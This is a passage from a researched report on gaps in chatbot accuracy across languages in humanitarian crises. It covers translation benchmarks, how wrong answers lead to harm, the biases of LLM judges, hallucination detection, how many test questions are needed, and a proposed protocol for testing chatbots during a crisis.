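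The factual scores are the weakest part of the dataset, as Taraaz acknowledges. The linguists could look up laws, phone numbers and the names of organisations, but they did not always check them fully. The LLM judge had no search tool, so it scored accuracy without looking anything up. The evaluation is therefore better evidence of whether answers were clear, safe and usable than of how often they were false.

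Respond Crisis Translation has an interest in the result because it provides human translators and argues that machines should not replace them. The three models are also well behind current ones, which may write much better Pashto and Kurdish. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* has since built on the project to test safety filters.

### Translations, warnings and urgency

Translation is one of the main uses of AI in the Sudanese network and among aid workers generally, so translation errors could affect many people. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested four open-weight models on about 2,000 sentences related to COVID-19 in each of 30 languages, and scored each translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. By the paper's rule of thumb, a score below 20 means significant information is lost,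 and a score above 35 means the text is understandable.

The table shows scores for Aya 101, a general language model, and NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, in some of the languages.

| Language | Aya 101, from English | Aya 101, into English | NLLB-200, from English | NLLB-200, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 47 | 49 | 6 | 14 |
| Arabic | 25 | 36 | 40 | 46 |
| Pashto | 19 | 34 | 16 | 32 |
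| Amharic | 13 | 28 | 25 | 37 |
| Ganda | 7 | 27 | 22 | 39 |
| Tigrinya | 5 | 27 | 17 | 33 |
| Sorani Kurdish | 2 | 28 | 21 | 36 |

None of the four models produced usable translations from English into Tigrinya, which is spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, or into Sorani Kurdish. Llama 3.2 and X-ALMA scored below 10 in both. Ticona and Anastasopoulos recommend using only human translation for anything critical in these languages. NLLB-200 conveyed a rough meaning when translating into Ganda, a major language of Uganda, but the other three models failed. A tool that works in one place may therefore be useless in another.

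Translation into English was usually better than translation from English. An aid worker might understand most of what a Tigrinya speaker writes but send back a reply that the person cannot understand. Ticona and Anastasopoulos's own scores contradict their suggestion, made at one point, that understanding affected communities is harder than writing to them.

Some scores look like mistakes in the test. A model made for translation should not do worse in Spanish than in Tigrinya, as NLLB-200 apparently did. The general pattern is therefore more trustworthy than any single number. The models were small or several years old, and the study did not include the commercial chatbots that people mostly use.

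Even a readable translation can make a message seem more or less urgent. To test this, the researchers used software to translate 100 short crisis scenarios from English into more than 30 languages. Two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi rated half of the scenarios in English and half in their own language, on six levels from "not urgent" to "critical". Their ratings were broadly similar across languages, and most of those that changed differed by only one level. But a few scenarios rated critical in English were rated not urgent in translation, possibly because a key word such as "immediately" was mistranslated.

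Llama 3.2 was much less consistent. It rated one scenario "not urgent" in Chinese, "high" in English and "critical" in Spanish. It gave a usable rating for at least 80% of the scenarios in only 14 of 32 languages. In those languages, it tended to err on the side of caution. It raised about half of the scenarios it rated "medium" in English to "high" in translation.

Too much caution is also a problem when staff use the ratings to decide whom to help first, because the ratings are little help if half the messages are marked urgent. The model read machine-translated text, so the experiment can't show whether errors came from the translation or from the model's judgement. It also tested only one small model, so it doesn't show how a system such as CareLine would perform. An organisation that sorts messages automatically could test its own system by running the same message through it in each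 language.

Authorities may also want AI to write warnings directly in several languages. For *CrisiLangs*, Gonella, Menini and Guerini (2026) had native speakers translate 1,000 warnings from English into Italian, German, Greek and Bulgarian. They trained an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on all five languages. Because the original warnings were American, the researchers had to replace the emergency number 911 with Europe's 112.

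One native speaker of each language, experienced in crisis communication, chose the best of three generated warnings for each of 50 events. When the prompt included official emergency guidelines, the Bulgarian reviewer rejected all three warnings for 13 events because of errors in the text. In the other languages, reviewers rejected all three for at most one event. Without the guidelines, the Bulgarian reviewer could always choose a warning, though some still had faults. Automatic scores for Bulgarian were almost the same with and without the guidelines, so they did not reveal the problem.

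Each language had one reviewer, so the 13 is only a rough indication. Still, Bulgarian is an official EU language with a good deal of text online, and a careful agency might well add guidelines. The guidelines could improve the Greek warnings, as the Greek reviewer thought they did, but spoil the Bulgarian ones without anyone at the agency noticing.

### How an error becomes harm

Most wrong answers probably hurt nobody. The user doubts the answer, a neighbour corrects it, or the user wastes an hour walking. Serious harm is more likely when the user believes the answer, has no second source and does something they cannot undo.

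In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44% of people who used chatbots for news trusted AI-generated news, compared with 17% of those who did not. This may be because people who already trust AI are more likely to start using chatbots. CDAC Network, an alliance that works on communication with communities in crisis, argues in *The infrastructure of trust* that the format matters too, because a single confident reply can make an open question look settled.

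In the Sudan survey, 71% of the volunteers agreed that they usually needed to verify AI output, but 21% disagreed that urgent situations require human review. War also makes checking harder. Ali and colleagues found that volunteers turned to AI when they could not safely reach a doctor or an engineer, so they had nobody to tell them whether its answer was right. Prices, exchange rates and population movements changed within days, and some of the new facts had not yet been written down anywhere, so a chatbot could not find them.

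These conditions multiply, so a modest gap in accuracy can become a larger gap in harm. The following figures are invented.

| | Asks in English in a well-covered city | Asks in a low-resource language in a war zone |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 10% | 20% |
| The person believes it | 50% | 50% |
| No other source corrects it in time | 40% | 80% |
| The person acts on a wrong answer | 2% | 8% |

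In this example, the second person gets twice as many wrong answers as the first but acts on four times as many. If a local radio station or a hotline corrected enough errors to lower the 80% to 20%, the second person would act on the same number of wrong answers as the first, even if the chatbot had not improved.

Acting on a wrong chatbot answer does more harm when the person cannot reverse the action. Someone who goes to a clinic that has closed can go home. But a political refugee who has given an embassy their name and address cannot take that information back, and someone who treats tuberculosis with herbs for two months may infect their family.

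### Harm, error and risk

The evidence so far is far from showing that people have been harmed because a chatbot answered worse in their language. Most of it consists of errors found in tests, where nobody acted on the answers. These include the embassy advice, the missing medical warning and the Persian answers that left out the war in Iran. The tests show what the chatbots wrote, but not whether a refugee ever received the same reply and followed it.

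The most serious report of actual harm comes from Respond Crisis Translation, which says that asylum seekers who cannot get a translator rely on machine translation for their documents, and that officials often reject their claims because of "inconsistencies" the software introduced. The group helps people appeal such decisions, so its account is credible evidence that harm has occurred. But the account does not give the number of cases, so it cannot be used to estimate how often this happens. It also does not describe any individual cases or distinguish chatbots from older translation software.

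One British case shows how such translations enter the legal system. In October 2026 an immigration judge heard an appeal in which a witness had submitted a letter in English about the appellant's political activity in Egypt. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, describes how the judge noticed a stray sentence at the end offering to format the text as an affidavit. The witness explained that he had written the letter in Arabic, translated it with ChatGPT and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. Nobody argued that the translation made the evidence less reliable, and the case does not show that it did any harm.

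The daughter's check was a safeguard that many asylum seekers lack. Without it, a wrong date or a mistranslated rank in a political party might have looked like a contradiction in the appellant's story. That risk is plausible, but it did not happen in this case.

Other reported harms have different causes. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found errors in tools that British officials use to summarise asylum interviews and search for policy, and reported that experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July 2026. Those errors could affect people's lives, but the investigation concerns officials' tools and does not compare languages. UNHCR's *Hate speech and misinformation are creating real-world harm for displaced people* (2026) describes AI as worsening harms from false and hateful material, which is a separate issue from how chatbots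 answer questions.

Asking a chatbot can be dangerous even if the answer is good. One Sudanese volunteer said that on the front lines "having a phone was itself a crime", because fighters searched phones for signs of support for the other side. Other volunteers would not put lists of the people they helped into an AI tool. Tests that compare languages do not measure these dangers, but people have to weigh them too when deciding whether to ask.

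Harm from a language gap would be hard to prove. The person would have to survive, realise that the chatbot had misled them, keep the conversation and tell somebody who could investigate. The investigator would have to show that the same question in English would have produced a better answer at the time. Few people in a war would have any reason to go through this, so the shortage of proven cases is weak evidence of how many people have been harmed.

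### Is a poor answer better than none?

Chatbots could still do more good than harm in these languages, despite their errors. Many people in a crisis have no interpreter, no doctor they can reach and no local news. The International Rescue Committee (2026) makes this case when it urges technology companies to fund AI tools that connect refugees with healthcare, education and trusted information. NPR's test also found that chatbots left fewer false stories unchallenged than search results did, though only in English.

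The scoring used earlier for refusals, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for none and −*c* for a wrong one, also shows how good a chatbot has to be. If it is right with probability *p* and the person acts on whatever it answers, it is better than silence when

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* > 0, which means *c* < *p* / (1 − *p*)

If a chatbot answers correctly 91.3% of the time, the average English score in the BBC-based news test, asking it is worthwhile as long as a wrong answer does less than about 10.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. At the Hindi score of 79.3%, that limit falls to about 3.8 times, so a 12-point loss of accuracy lowers it by almost two-thirds. At 50% accuracy, asking is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good.

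The argument is therefore strong for questions where a mistake would do little harm. A rough translation of a notice about school hours is probably worth having at 75% accuracy, and so are ideas for calming frightened children, which one of the Sudanese volunteers asked for. The argument is weak for questions such as which road is free of mines. Similarly, Ali and colleagues would accept unverified output as provisional help in an emergency, but not as the only basis for a decision with serious consequences.

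People in a crisis also usually have other ways to get information. They ask relatives, follow a local radio station or wait, and a confident answer from a chatbot may lead them to stop doing so. If those sources are right more often than the chatbot, relying on it instead leaves people worse informed, even if most of its answers are correct. Where people have no other source, that is partly the result of funding decisions. CDAC Network's *Information as aid 2.0*, which draws on Lebanon, Sudan and Myanmar, calls for funding local networks that share and verify information. A donor could fund those instead of a chatbot, or fund both.

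Accuracy tests cannot show how these gaps affect people in a crisis, because they don't measure what people would have done without a chatbot. A better study would randomly give some people a chatbot in their own language and others the usual hotline or information page, then record whether they found the open clinic, met the registration deadline or paid a smuggler they did not need. It would have to report results separately by language and type of question, and begin with questions where an error does little damage. The IRC says it is evaluating its pilots for response quality, efficiency and unintended effects. If it also compared the decisions of chatbot users in, say, Spanish and Pashto with those of people who had only the hotline, it could show in which languages its chatbot helps.

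## How can reliability across languages be measured?

A crisis test needs both translated and locally written questions. Researchers can measure how much the prompt language matters by translating the same questions into each language, but these questions reflect the interests of whoever wrote the originals. Locally written questions are closer to what people in a place ask, but they differ between languages, as in the BBC-based test, so a lower score may only mean that the questions were harder.

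### Translated questions and local questions

In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) checked whether translated tests can replace locally written ones. They machine-translated MMLU, a large English set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. They then checked whether the translated tests ranked 29 models in the same order as tests written in Estonian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Lithuanian.

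Agreement on how models rank reached 0.89 for local exams that cover similar subjects to MMLU and was 0.51 for SwedishFacts, a set of questions about Swedish people and events. These figures are Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the tests agreed on about 19 pairs in 20 in the first case and three in four in the second.

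Strong models do well on almost any test, so similar rankings alone don't show that two tests measure the same thing. Thellmann and colleagues therefore checked whether a model's score on a translated test helped predict its score on a local one, after accounting for the model's size and general command of the language. It clearly helped in four of seven comparisons. They found no significant help for SwedishFacts, which may be partly because it was the only test without answer options.

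*MultiLoKo* (2025) compared local and translated questions in 31 languages. For some languages, the models' average scores on the two sets differed by almost 15 points, but the ranking of the models was the same. A developer can therefore use a translated test to find out which model is better on average, but an aid organisation relying on the same test could misjudge how well any model works in Pashto.

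Tests that use local questions also have limits. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,064 questions that native speakers wrote from local sources in 11 language groups, including Thai, Malay and Russian. The researchers asked 21 models each question five times. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 67.9% correctly, but the researchers also used it to grade the answers. They had also revised or replaced some of the questions that three other models could answer reliably, so the scores are lower than they would be on ordinary questions.

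Chen and colleagues asked each question only in its own language, so a gap between Thai and French scores could come from the language or from the subject or difficulty of the questions. They also required answers that never change and were established by the end of 2023, whereas answers to questions about a crisis are often recent and can change.

### Varying the language and the place separately

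Suppose researchers collect 200 questions from people in Minneapolis and 200 from people in the town on the Shabelle, and ask all 400 in both English and Somali. The scores below are invented.

| | Questions from Minneapolis | Questions from the Shabelle town |
|---|---|---|
| Asked in English | 90% | 50% |
| Asked in Somali | 76% | 56% |

A test that asked each community's questions only in its main language would compare 90% in English for Minneapolis with 56% in Somali for the town. Readers would probably attribute the 34-point gap to Somali, even though the town's score would be 6 points lower in English. The test would also miss the 14 points that Somali speakers in Minneapolis lose when they ask in Somali, because it would leave them out.

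The questions within a column are the same, so any difference there comes from the language or the translation. Differences between columns also reflect how hard the questions were, because the two communities asked about different things. Researchers can reduce that problem by matching questions by type, such as questions about which bridge is open, or by asking the same questions about several places, as Afolabi and colleagues did with official statistics.

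Questions should be translated in both directions. If every Somali question is translated from English, awkward wording will always put Somali at a disadvantage. Writing half of the questions in Somali first spreads the awkward wording across both languages.

Researchers also have to decide which place's facts and laws to judge answers by. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, in which the Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by Canadian law. One prompt concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested anything there.

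### Changing only the language of the source

da Silva and Eicher controlled more than most, since they changed only the language of the article that the model read. Their average gap to English, 0.078, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.072 to 0.084. That is about 17% of the English score, though it doesn't mean that models got 17% fewer questions right, because the score measures overlap in wording.

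Most of that gap also appeared in Portuguese, which scored 0.061 below English. The 16 other languages averaged only 0.016 below Portuguese, though some scored much lower, such as Ayacucho Quechua (0.059 below Portuguese) and Fon, a language of Benin (0.043 below).

The scoring may explain part of the gap between English and Portuguese scores. The reference answers were in English, and most of the questions came from the English articles. A model that reads the Portuguese article can't reuse the English article's wording, so it may lose points for a correct paraphrase. If so, 0.016 is closer to the average drop in a language's score from having less text.

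Even so, several checks suggest that the gap is real. It was between 0.070 and 0.079 in three repeated runs. It was somewhat larger for articles published after a model's knowledge cutoff (0.086) than for older ones (0.076), so training on the older texts may have made the gap look smaller. In a small test with 36 questions, models scored 0.285 without the article. Giving them the article in English added 0.147, in Portuguese 0.087 and in Fon only 0.006.

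da Silva and Eicher found no clear effect of script or tokenisation (how a model splits text into the fragments it processes). Languages in non-Latin scripts had no larger gaps than others, but there were only three of them: Nepali, Georgian and Amharic. Languages that split into more fragments tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.46, but this fell to 0.10 once the researchers allowed for resource class. Script mattered much more on ECLeKTic, probably because models there had to recall names, whereas here they could read them.

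In the human check, English-speaking crowd workers compared pairs of answers to the same question. In 61.6% of 138 clear choices, they preferred the answer based on the language with more resources. They hardly agreed with one another when they rated single answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.072 on whether an answer was adequate and 0.154 on how many of the expected facts it contained. The human check therefore supports the direction of the gap between languages, but the estimate of its size depends on the automatic score.

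All the articles came from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website, which publishes professional translations in languages that few other publishers cover. These translations allow an unusually well-controlled comparison, but the articles lack the half-finished sentences, local abbreviations and conflicting numbers of a flood report.

### Who marks the answers

Grading by native speakers is slow and expensive, so many researchers use an LLM judge instead. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used one. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with people or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes that language was English, where a check is least needed. Eight papers had no such comparison, including three that covered low-resource languages. One study in the review found that when people disagreed about an answer, GPT-4 tended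 to give the higher score, especially in low-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. This bias would hide part of the gap in reliability between languages.

Vij and colleagues, from AI safety institutes and similar offices in Singapore, Japan, Kenya and several other countries, measured how far an AI model's judgments of chatbot answers differ from people's. They put harmful and borderline requests in ten languages to two older open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model and human annotators each judged whether the answers were acceptable.

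| Language | Judge and annotators disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| English, Cantonese, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |

The ranking of languages doesn't follow the amount of text available in each, since Japanese did worst and Swahili was among the best. Some of the differences may come from the prompts. Attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions caused the most disagreement outside English, and the Cantonese set contained no such prompts. Most languages also had few annotators, and some annotators may have been stricter than others.

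The judge and the annotators disagreed most often about answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. One model, asked about DNA-testing a named person's hair, explained what the sample needed and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the annotator rejected it. A judge could make the same mistake with a crisis answer that opens with "conditions may change" and then names the wrong bridge.

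The annotators' marks put answers in other languages within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. In Japanese and Telugu, the judge's marks differed from the annotators' marks at a rate about as large as the entire gap the test was meant to measure. The exercise tested safeguards rather than factual accuracy, and a newer judge may do better. But Gemini 2.5 Flash also made clear errors as a judge in the refugee evaluation, so researchers should recheck any judge in each language.

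A judge that is weaker in one language can create a false gap between languages. Suppose a chatbot is right 85% of the time in both English and Telugu, and the judge never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 3% of the right ones in English and 12% in Telugu. The measured scores would be 82.5% in English and 74.8% in Telugu, almost 8 points apart.

Researchers can correct for this if native speakers mark a random sample of answers in each language. Let *a* be the share of all answers that the judge accepts, *s* the share of right answers that it accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The true accuracy is then

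*p* = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For Telugu, this gives 0.748 / 0.88 = 0.85. But the sample has to be fairly large, because the 12% has a standard error of 4.6 points if the native speakers check only 50 right answers.

### Software that looks for invented facts

A model hallucinates when it writes a fluent statement that the facts or its source don't support. Software that detects hallucinations could mark answers in a test or warn users, but in the 2026 benchmarks it works less well in some languages than in others.

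For *Halluverse-M³*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a language model to insert one error into each of many correct answers and summaries in English, Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. They asked 14 models whether the error was a changed name, a changed relation (such as a date or a cause) or an invented statement. Every model did best in English and worst in Hindi. GPT-4o, the most accurate model, scored 88.6% in English and 81.2% in Hindi on answers to questions, and 80.2% in English and 71.6% in Hindi on summaries. Invented statements were the hardest to identify.

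GPT-4o had an advantage because it had inserted the errors itself. The models also saw the correct text next to the altered version, which makes the task much easier than noticing an error in a chatbot's reply. The 81.2% in Hindi is therefore not an estimate of how many false statements GPT-4o would catch in practice.

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, trained software to mark words that a Wikipedia passage did not support, and used it on answers from five open models. Depending on the model, it found at least one such word in 1–7% of English answers, 4–17% of German, 8–52% of Danish and 18–60% of Icelandic. The models may invent more in Icelandic, but Thoresen and Smart acknowledge that the software may also raise more false alarms in smaller languages. The benchmark can't separate these two effects.

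*MultiHaluDet* (2026) describes a detector that reads a model's internal activity. On one test with older, small models, it scored about 98 out of 100 in English and 96 in French. It did less well in Bengali and Amharic. The best earlier method scored 95 in English but only 62 in Amharic. Detection therefore tends to be least reliable in the languages where people have the fewest other ways to check an answer, and it can't yet replace native speakers in a test.

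### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a chatbot's answers to parallel questions in English and another language would turn out like this:

| | Right in the other language | Wrong in the other language |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 76% | 12% |
| Wrong in English | 4% | 8% |

Suppose a chatbot answers the same questions in English and in another language, and is right 88% of the time in English and 80% in the other language. It answers 12% of the questions correctly only in English and 4% correctly only in the other language. The 8-point gap is the difference between these two shares, because the chatbot does equally well in both languages on all the other questions. A paired test checks whether the two shares differ by more than would be expected by chance.

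Researchers usually want 80% power at the 5% level. That means a test should find a real gap of the assumed size four times out of five, and should find a gap that doesn't exist only one time in 20. The two requirements correspond to the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 below. With *d* for the gap (0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08) and *q* for the share of questions on which the languages differ (0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16), a paired test needs

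*n* = (1.96 × √*q* + 0.84 × √(*q* − *d*²))² / *d*²

= (1.96 × 0.4 + 0.84 × 0.392)² / 0.0064 ≈ 194 questions.

In such a test, the chatbot would answer about 23 questions correctly only in English and about eight correctly only in the other language. If you tossed a fair coin 31 times, you would get a split at least that uneven about 1% of the time.

If researchers write separate questions for each language, they can only compare the two averages. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, uses a standard approximation for this case. With *p*₁ = 0.88 and *p*₂ = 0.80, one common version is

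*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *d*²

= 7.84 × (0.1056 + 0.16) / 0.0064 ≈ 325 questions in each language.

Using different questions in each language would mean writing and checking 650 questions, instead of writing and translating 194. Translation requires fewer because each question is compared with itself, so hard questions count against both languages equally. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes the same argument for comparing two models.

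Smaller gaps need far more questions. If a chatbot answered 10% of questions correctly only in English and 6% correctly only in the other language, the gap would be 4 points and the paired test would need about 780 questions. Testing several languages also raises the number. With ten languages and no real gaps, the chance of finding at least one false gap could reach 40%. Using a 0.5% significance level for each language lowers that chance to at most 5%, but raises the 194 questions needed for the larger gap to about 330.

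These numbers assume that each question is about a different event. If a chatbot's search misses the only local report on a flood, the chatbot will probably get every question about that flood wrong, so five questions on it give much less information than five questions on five floods. With *m* questions per event and a correlation *r* between their results, researchers need to multiply the sample by

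1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

With five questions per event and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the test needs about 427 questions on 86 events. If the correlation were 1, five questions on an event would give no more information than one. Da Silva and Eicher allowed for this correlation by resampling whole articles, not single questions, when they calculated their confidence interval.

Repeating a question shows how much a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, but it adds no new events. If half of the variance comes from the choice of questions and half from the chatbot's inconsistency, asking each question five times cuts the variance to 60% of what it would be with a single run, and more runs can't bring it below 50%.

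Many published results seem to ignore at least some of this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40–60% too small. A gap reported as three standard errors would then be only 1.2 to 1.8 correctly calculated standard errors, and could easily be due to chance.

### A protocol for a crisis test

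Each of the main tests so far has got some of this right. The broadcasters tested the free public chatbots and had journalists mark the answers, the American election test used complete answers from official sources, and Chen and colleagues ran every question five times. A crisis test could combine these as follows:

1. Collect questions from people in the affected area, for example from a hotline or a radio call-in programme, after removing personal details. Add some that outsiders such as aid workers ask. Take only one or two per event.
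2. Ask someone who knows the area to find each answer in local sources, save a copy and write down when the answer was true. "The north bridge is closed" might hold from 09:00 to 16:30 on one day. A second person checks it.
3. Have people translate the questions in both directions and put them the way a speaker would, including place names. Vij and colleagues found that literal translations were not good enough.
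4. Use the public product with search switched on, from a connection in the area, in a new conversation without stored memories. Ask in all the languages within a few minutes of one another and in random order, so that a correction published at noon can't benefit only one of them. Save the answer, the links, the time and the name of the model.
5. Repeat each question at least five times. Report the average, not the most common answer, because a person in a crisis will usually ask once.
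6. Train two native speakers per language on the same examples and let them mark the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. A third settles disagreements. If there are too many answers, an LLM judge can mark the rest, with the correction described above.

Annotators agree more when they are trained. In *Halluverse-M³*, two trained native speakers of each language classified the error in each text, and their agreement ranged from 0.74 in Hindi to 0.83 in English. They agreed far more than the crowd workers whom da Silva and Eicher asked whether an answer was adequate, presumably because the trained annotators had clear definitions and a narrower question.

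Companies change their public chatbots without notice, so nobody can rerun a test exactly, and the saved answers are the only lasting record.

The graders then give each answer one of five marks.

| Mark | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Right | The answer was true when the user asked and includes every condition the user needs |
| Wrong | The answer was never true, or is true of another place |
| Outdated | The answer used to be true but no longer was |
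| Refused | The chatbot gives no answer, even if it politely suggests something else |
| Needlessly hedged | The answer weakens or avoids a claim that the evidence supports |

When an answer fits two marks, graders should choose the more harmful one. An incomplete answer counts as wrong if the missing part could change what the person does, such as the fact that they need a permit to cross the bridge. Graders must also recognise refusals by their meaning. Vij and colleagues found that models refused indirectly in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, so software that counts phrases like "I can't help" would miss many refusals.

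### Weighting the errors by harm

The five counts show what went wrong, but a mistake about a clinic's opening hours counts as much as one about a minefield. Before anyone sees the answers, people who know the crisis should weight each question by how much harm a false answer could do. Suppose a chatbot makes ten errors in English, all about opening hours, and seven in Pashto, five about opening hours and two about mined roads. If an error about opening hours counts as 1 and one about mines as 20, the Pashto errors, though fewer, add up to 45 and the English errors to 10.

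Reliability scores need to weight outdated answers separately. A day-old bread price is still roughly useful, but a list of safe roads from yesterday may be more dangerous than an obviously absurd answer, because it looks right to anyone who knows the area.

The weights are judgements, and they can change which chatbot looks best. In the test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 gave 55.1% right and 43.2% wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.7 gave 39.5% right and 21.7% wrong ones, and avoided a definite answer for the remaining 38.8%. On the scale used earlier for refusals, with −*c* for a wrong answer, the two are equal when

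55.1 − 43.2*c* = 39.5 − 21.7*c*, so *c* ≈ 0.73

Claude Opus 4.7 does better whenever a wrong answer does more than about three-quarters as much harm as a right one does good. It would overtake Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had 67.9% right and 29.6% wrong, only if the harm were more than 3.6 times the good. Researchers should therefore publish the unweighted counts and show the range of weights over which their conclusion holds.

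### Scoring disputed facts

Some questions have no single right answer at the time of the test. Before testing the chatbots, a panel that includes speakers of each side's language should sort the questions into settled, disputed and unknown, based on the evidence rather than on whether a government denies something. For each disputed question, the panel should record the main accounts, who gave each one and when.

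Take the disputed airstrike described earlier, with 40 dead by the hospital's count and 12 by the army's. Graders could mark the answers like this:

| Answer | Mark |
|---|---|
| The hospital reports 40 dead and the army 12, and nobody has confirmed either figure | Right |
| The strike killed 40 people | Wrong, because it presents one side's figure as established |
| The strike killed about 25 people | Wrong, because nobody has reported that figure |
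| The hospital reports 31 dead (its figure from the day before) | Outdated |
| Casualty figures vary | Needlessly hedged, because the chatbot could have given both figures |

On a settled question, an answer with a false balance counts as needlessly hedged. If the panel can't agree whether a question is settled, it is better to leave the question out of the score but still publish the answers.

Researchers should total the scores for disputed questions separately, because a chatbot can be accurate about opening hours but one-sided about the war. Graders who read both languages should also note which side's account each answer favours. If the Hebrew answer gives only the army's figure and the Arabic answer gives only the hospital's, both get the same accuracy mark, so researchers have to count such pairs separately to detect the difference.

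An answer's mark also depends on when the chatbot gives it. If investigators reach the site on the third day and establish that 38 people died, the question is settled, and a later answer that gives only the two earlier figures is outdated.

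## What narrows the gap?

Chatbots can narrow the gap by using English for facts recorded in English and local sources for facts recorded locally. Neither approach helps if nobody has written the fact down, so people in a crisis also need a way to reach someone who knows it. Researchers have tested these remedies mostly on exam questions and encyclopedia facts, and nobody seems to have compared them during an actual crisis.

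### Answering through English

A developer can have a chatbot translate each question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. The model can then use everything it learned from English text, but either translation may change a name, a number or a condition.

*Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (Mitra and Agrawal, 2026) compared this with direct answering on two small open models. One test used questions about a short passage, and the other used harder questions that required outside knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Urdu and Yoruba.

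| Model and test | Original language | English | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B, reading | 46.0 | 85.4 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading | 44.6 | 44.3 | 44.3 |
| Qwen 3 4B, knowledge | 28.6 | 35.9 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 23.5 | 29.4 | 33.7 |

Translating the reading test into English almost doubled Qwen's score but did not improve Llama's. Llama's result is hard to explain, because bad translations should have hurt Qwen too, and Llama scored 82% on English text in the group of high-resource languages. Translating the question but not the passage was not enough. On the knowledge questions, both models did best when they were given English and the other language side by side, but the average gap between Qwen's confidence and its accuracy then grew from 12.8 to 17.6 points.

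Machine translation doesn't always make models perform worse. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) compared human and machine translations of reasoning questions across 43 languages, and the two models it tested did no worse on the machine translations. But the questions were carefully written, and a message typed during a flood may contain misspellings and local abbreviations.

*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) found that models answering questions in other languages were usually more accurate when they reasoned in English than when they reasoned in the question's language. But when they reasoned in English on maths problems, translation errors accounted for about 77% of wrong answers in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones. An LLM judge identified those errors, so the shares are approximate.

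English looks less useful for local facts. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) found that GPT and Gemini models answered factual questions better in the original language than in English translation, in every language tested. GPT-5.5 also did better in the original language on local exam questions tested by Romanou and colleagues.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, suggest why such results conflict. They gave about 80 models two sets of questions in English and in 13 other languages. General questions had the same answer everywhere, while local questions concerned one country's laws, history or customs. The researchers estimated each model's ability *θ* and each question's difficulty *b*, with the chance of a right answer given by

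*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

They then calculated three gaps:

- general gap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on general questions
- local gap = the same difference on local questions
- knowledge gap = local gap − general gap

The general gap averaged −0.79, which would lower a 50% chance of a right answer in English to 31% in the local language. The local gap was +0.48 for Chinese and +0.42 for French, but averaged −0.27 for Telugu and Nepali. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly did better on local questions in the local language than in English.

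For Telugu and Nepali, the knowledge gap is −0.27 − (−1.22) = +0.95. The gap was positive in 98% of model-language combinations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can usually access local knowledge more easily in the local language, but that their weaker command of the language often hides this advantage.

Translation may explain part of that result. The general questions were translated from English, while Claude Sonnet 4 translated the local ones into English. If translation makes questions harder in both directions, the two losses add up in the knowledge gap instead of cancelling out. Native speakers removed poor translations, which should have limited the problem.

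Someone choosing which language to ask in can ignore the knowledge gap and consider only the local gap. A local question is probably best asked in the local language when using a leading commercial model, but English may still be better with a smaller model and a language such as Nepali. The test questions were all multiple-choice, so neither rule is certain to hold for open-ended questions, such as one about a road closure.

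### Searching in two languages

For recent facts, the language of the search matters more than the knowledge stored in the model. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on encyclopedia questions, using Wikipedia as the source. When the query was in Arabic, the right passage was among the first 50 results for 13.4% of questions. Translating the query into English raised this to 23.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for Korean questions rose from 36.0 to 47.7, but Qwen3-235B's score for German questions fell from 63.8 to 60.7.

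Park and colleagues attribute most of the gain to where the evidence was. English Wikipedia contained it in 73% of cases, and none of the six other editions they compared contained it in more than 1.4%. But among questions tied to a particular region, the evidence was only in the local Wikipedia for around a fifth of those associated with Arabic, French or Spanish, and a quarter of those associated with Russian. A chatbot that searched only in English would miss that evidence, and would probably miss more if asked about a bridge on the Shabelle.

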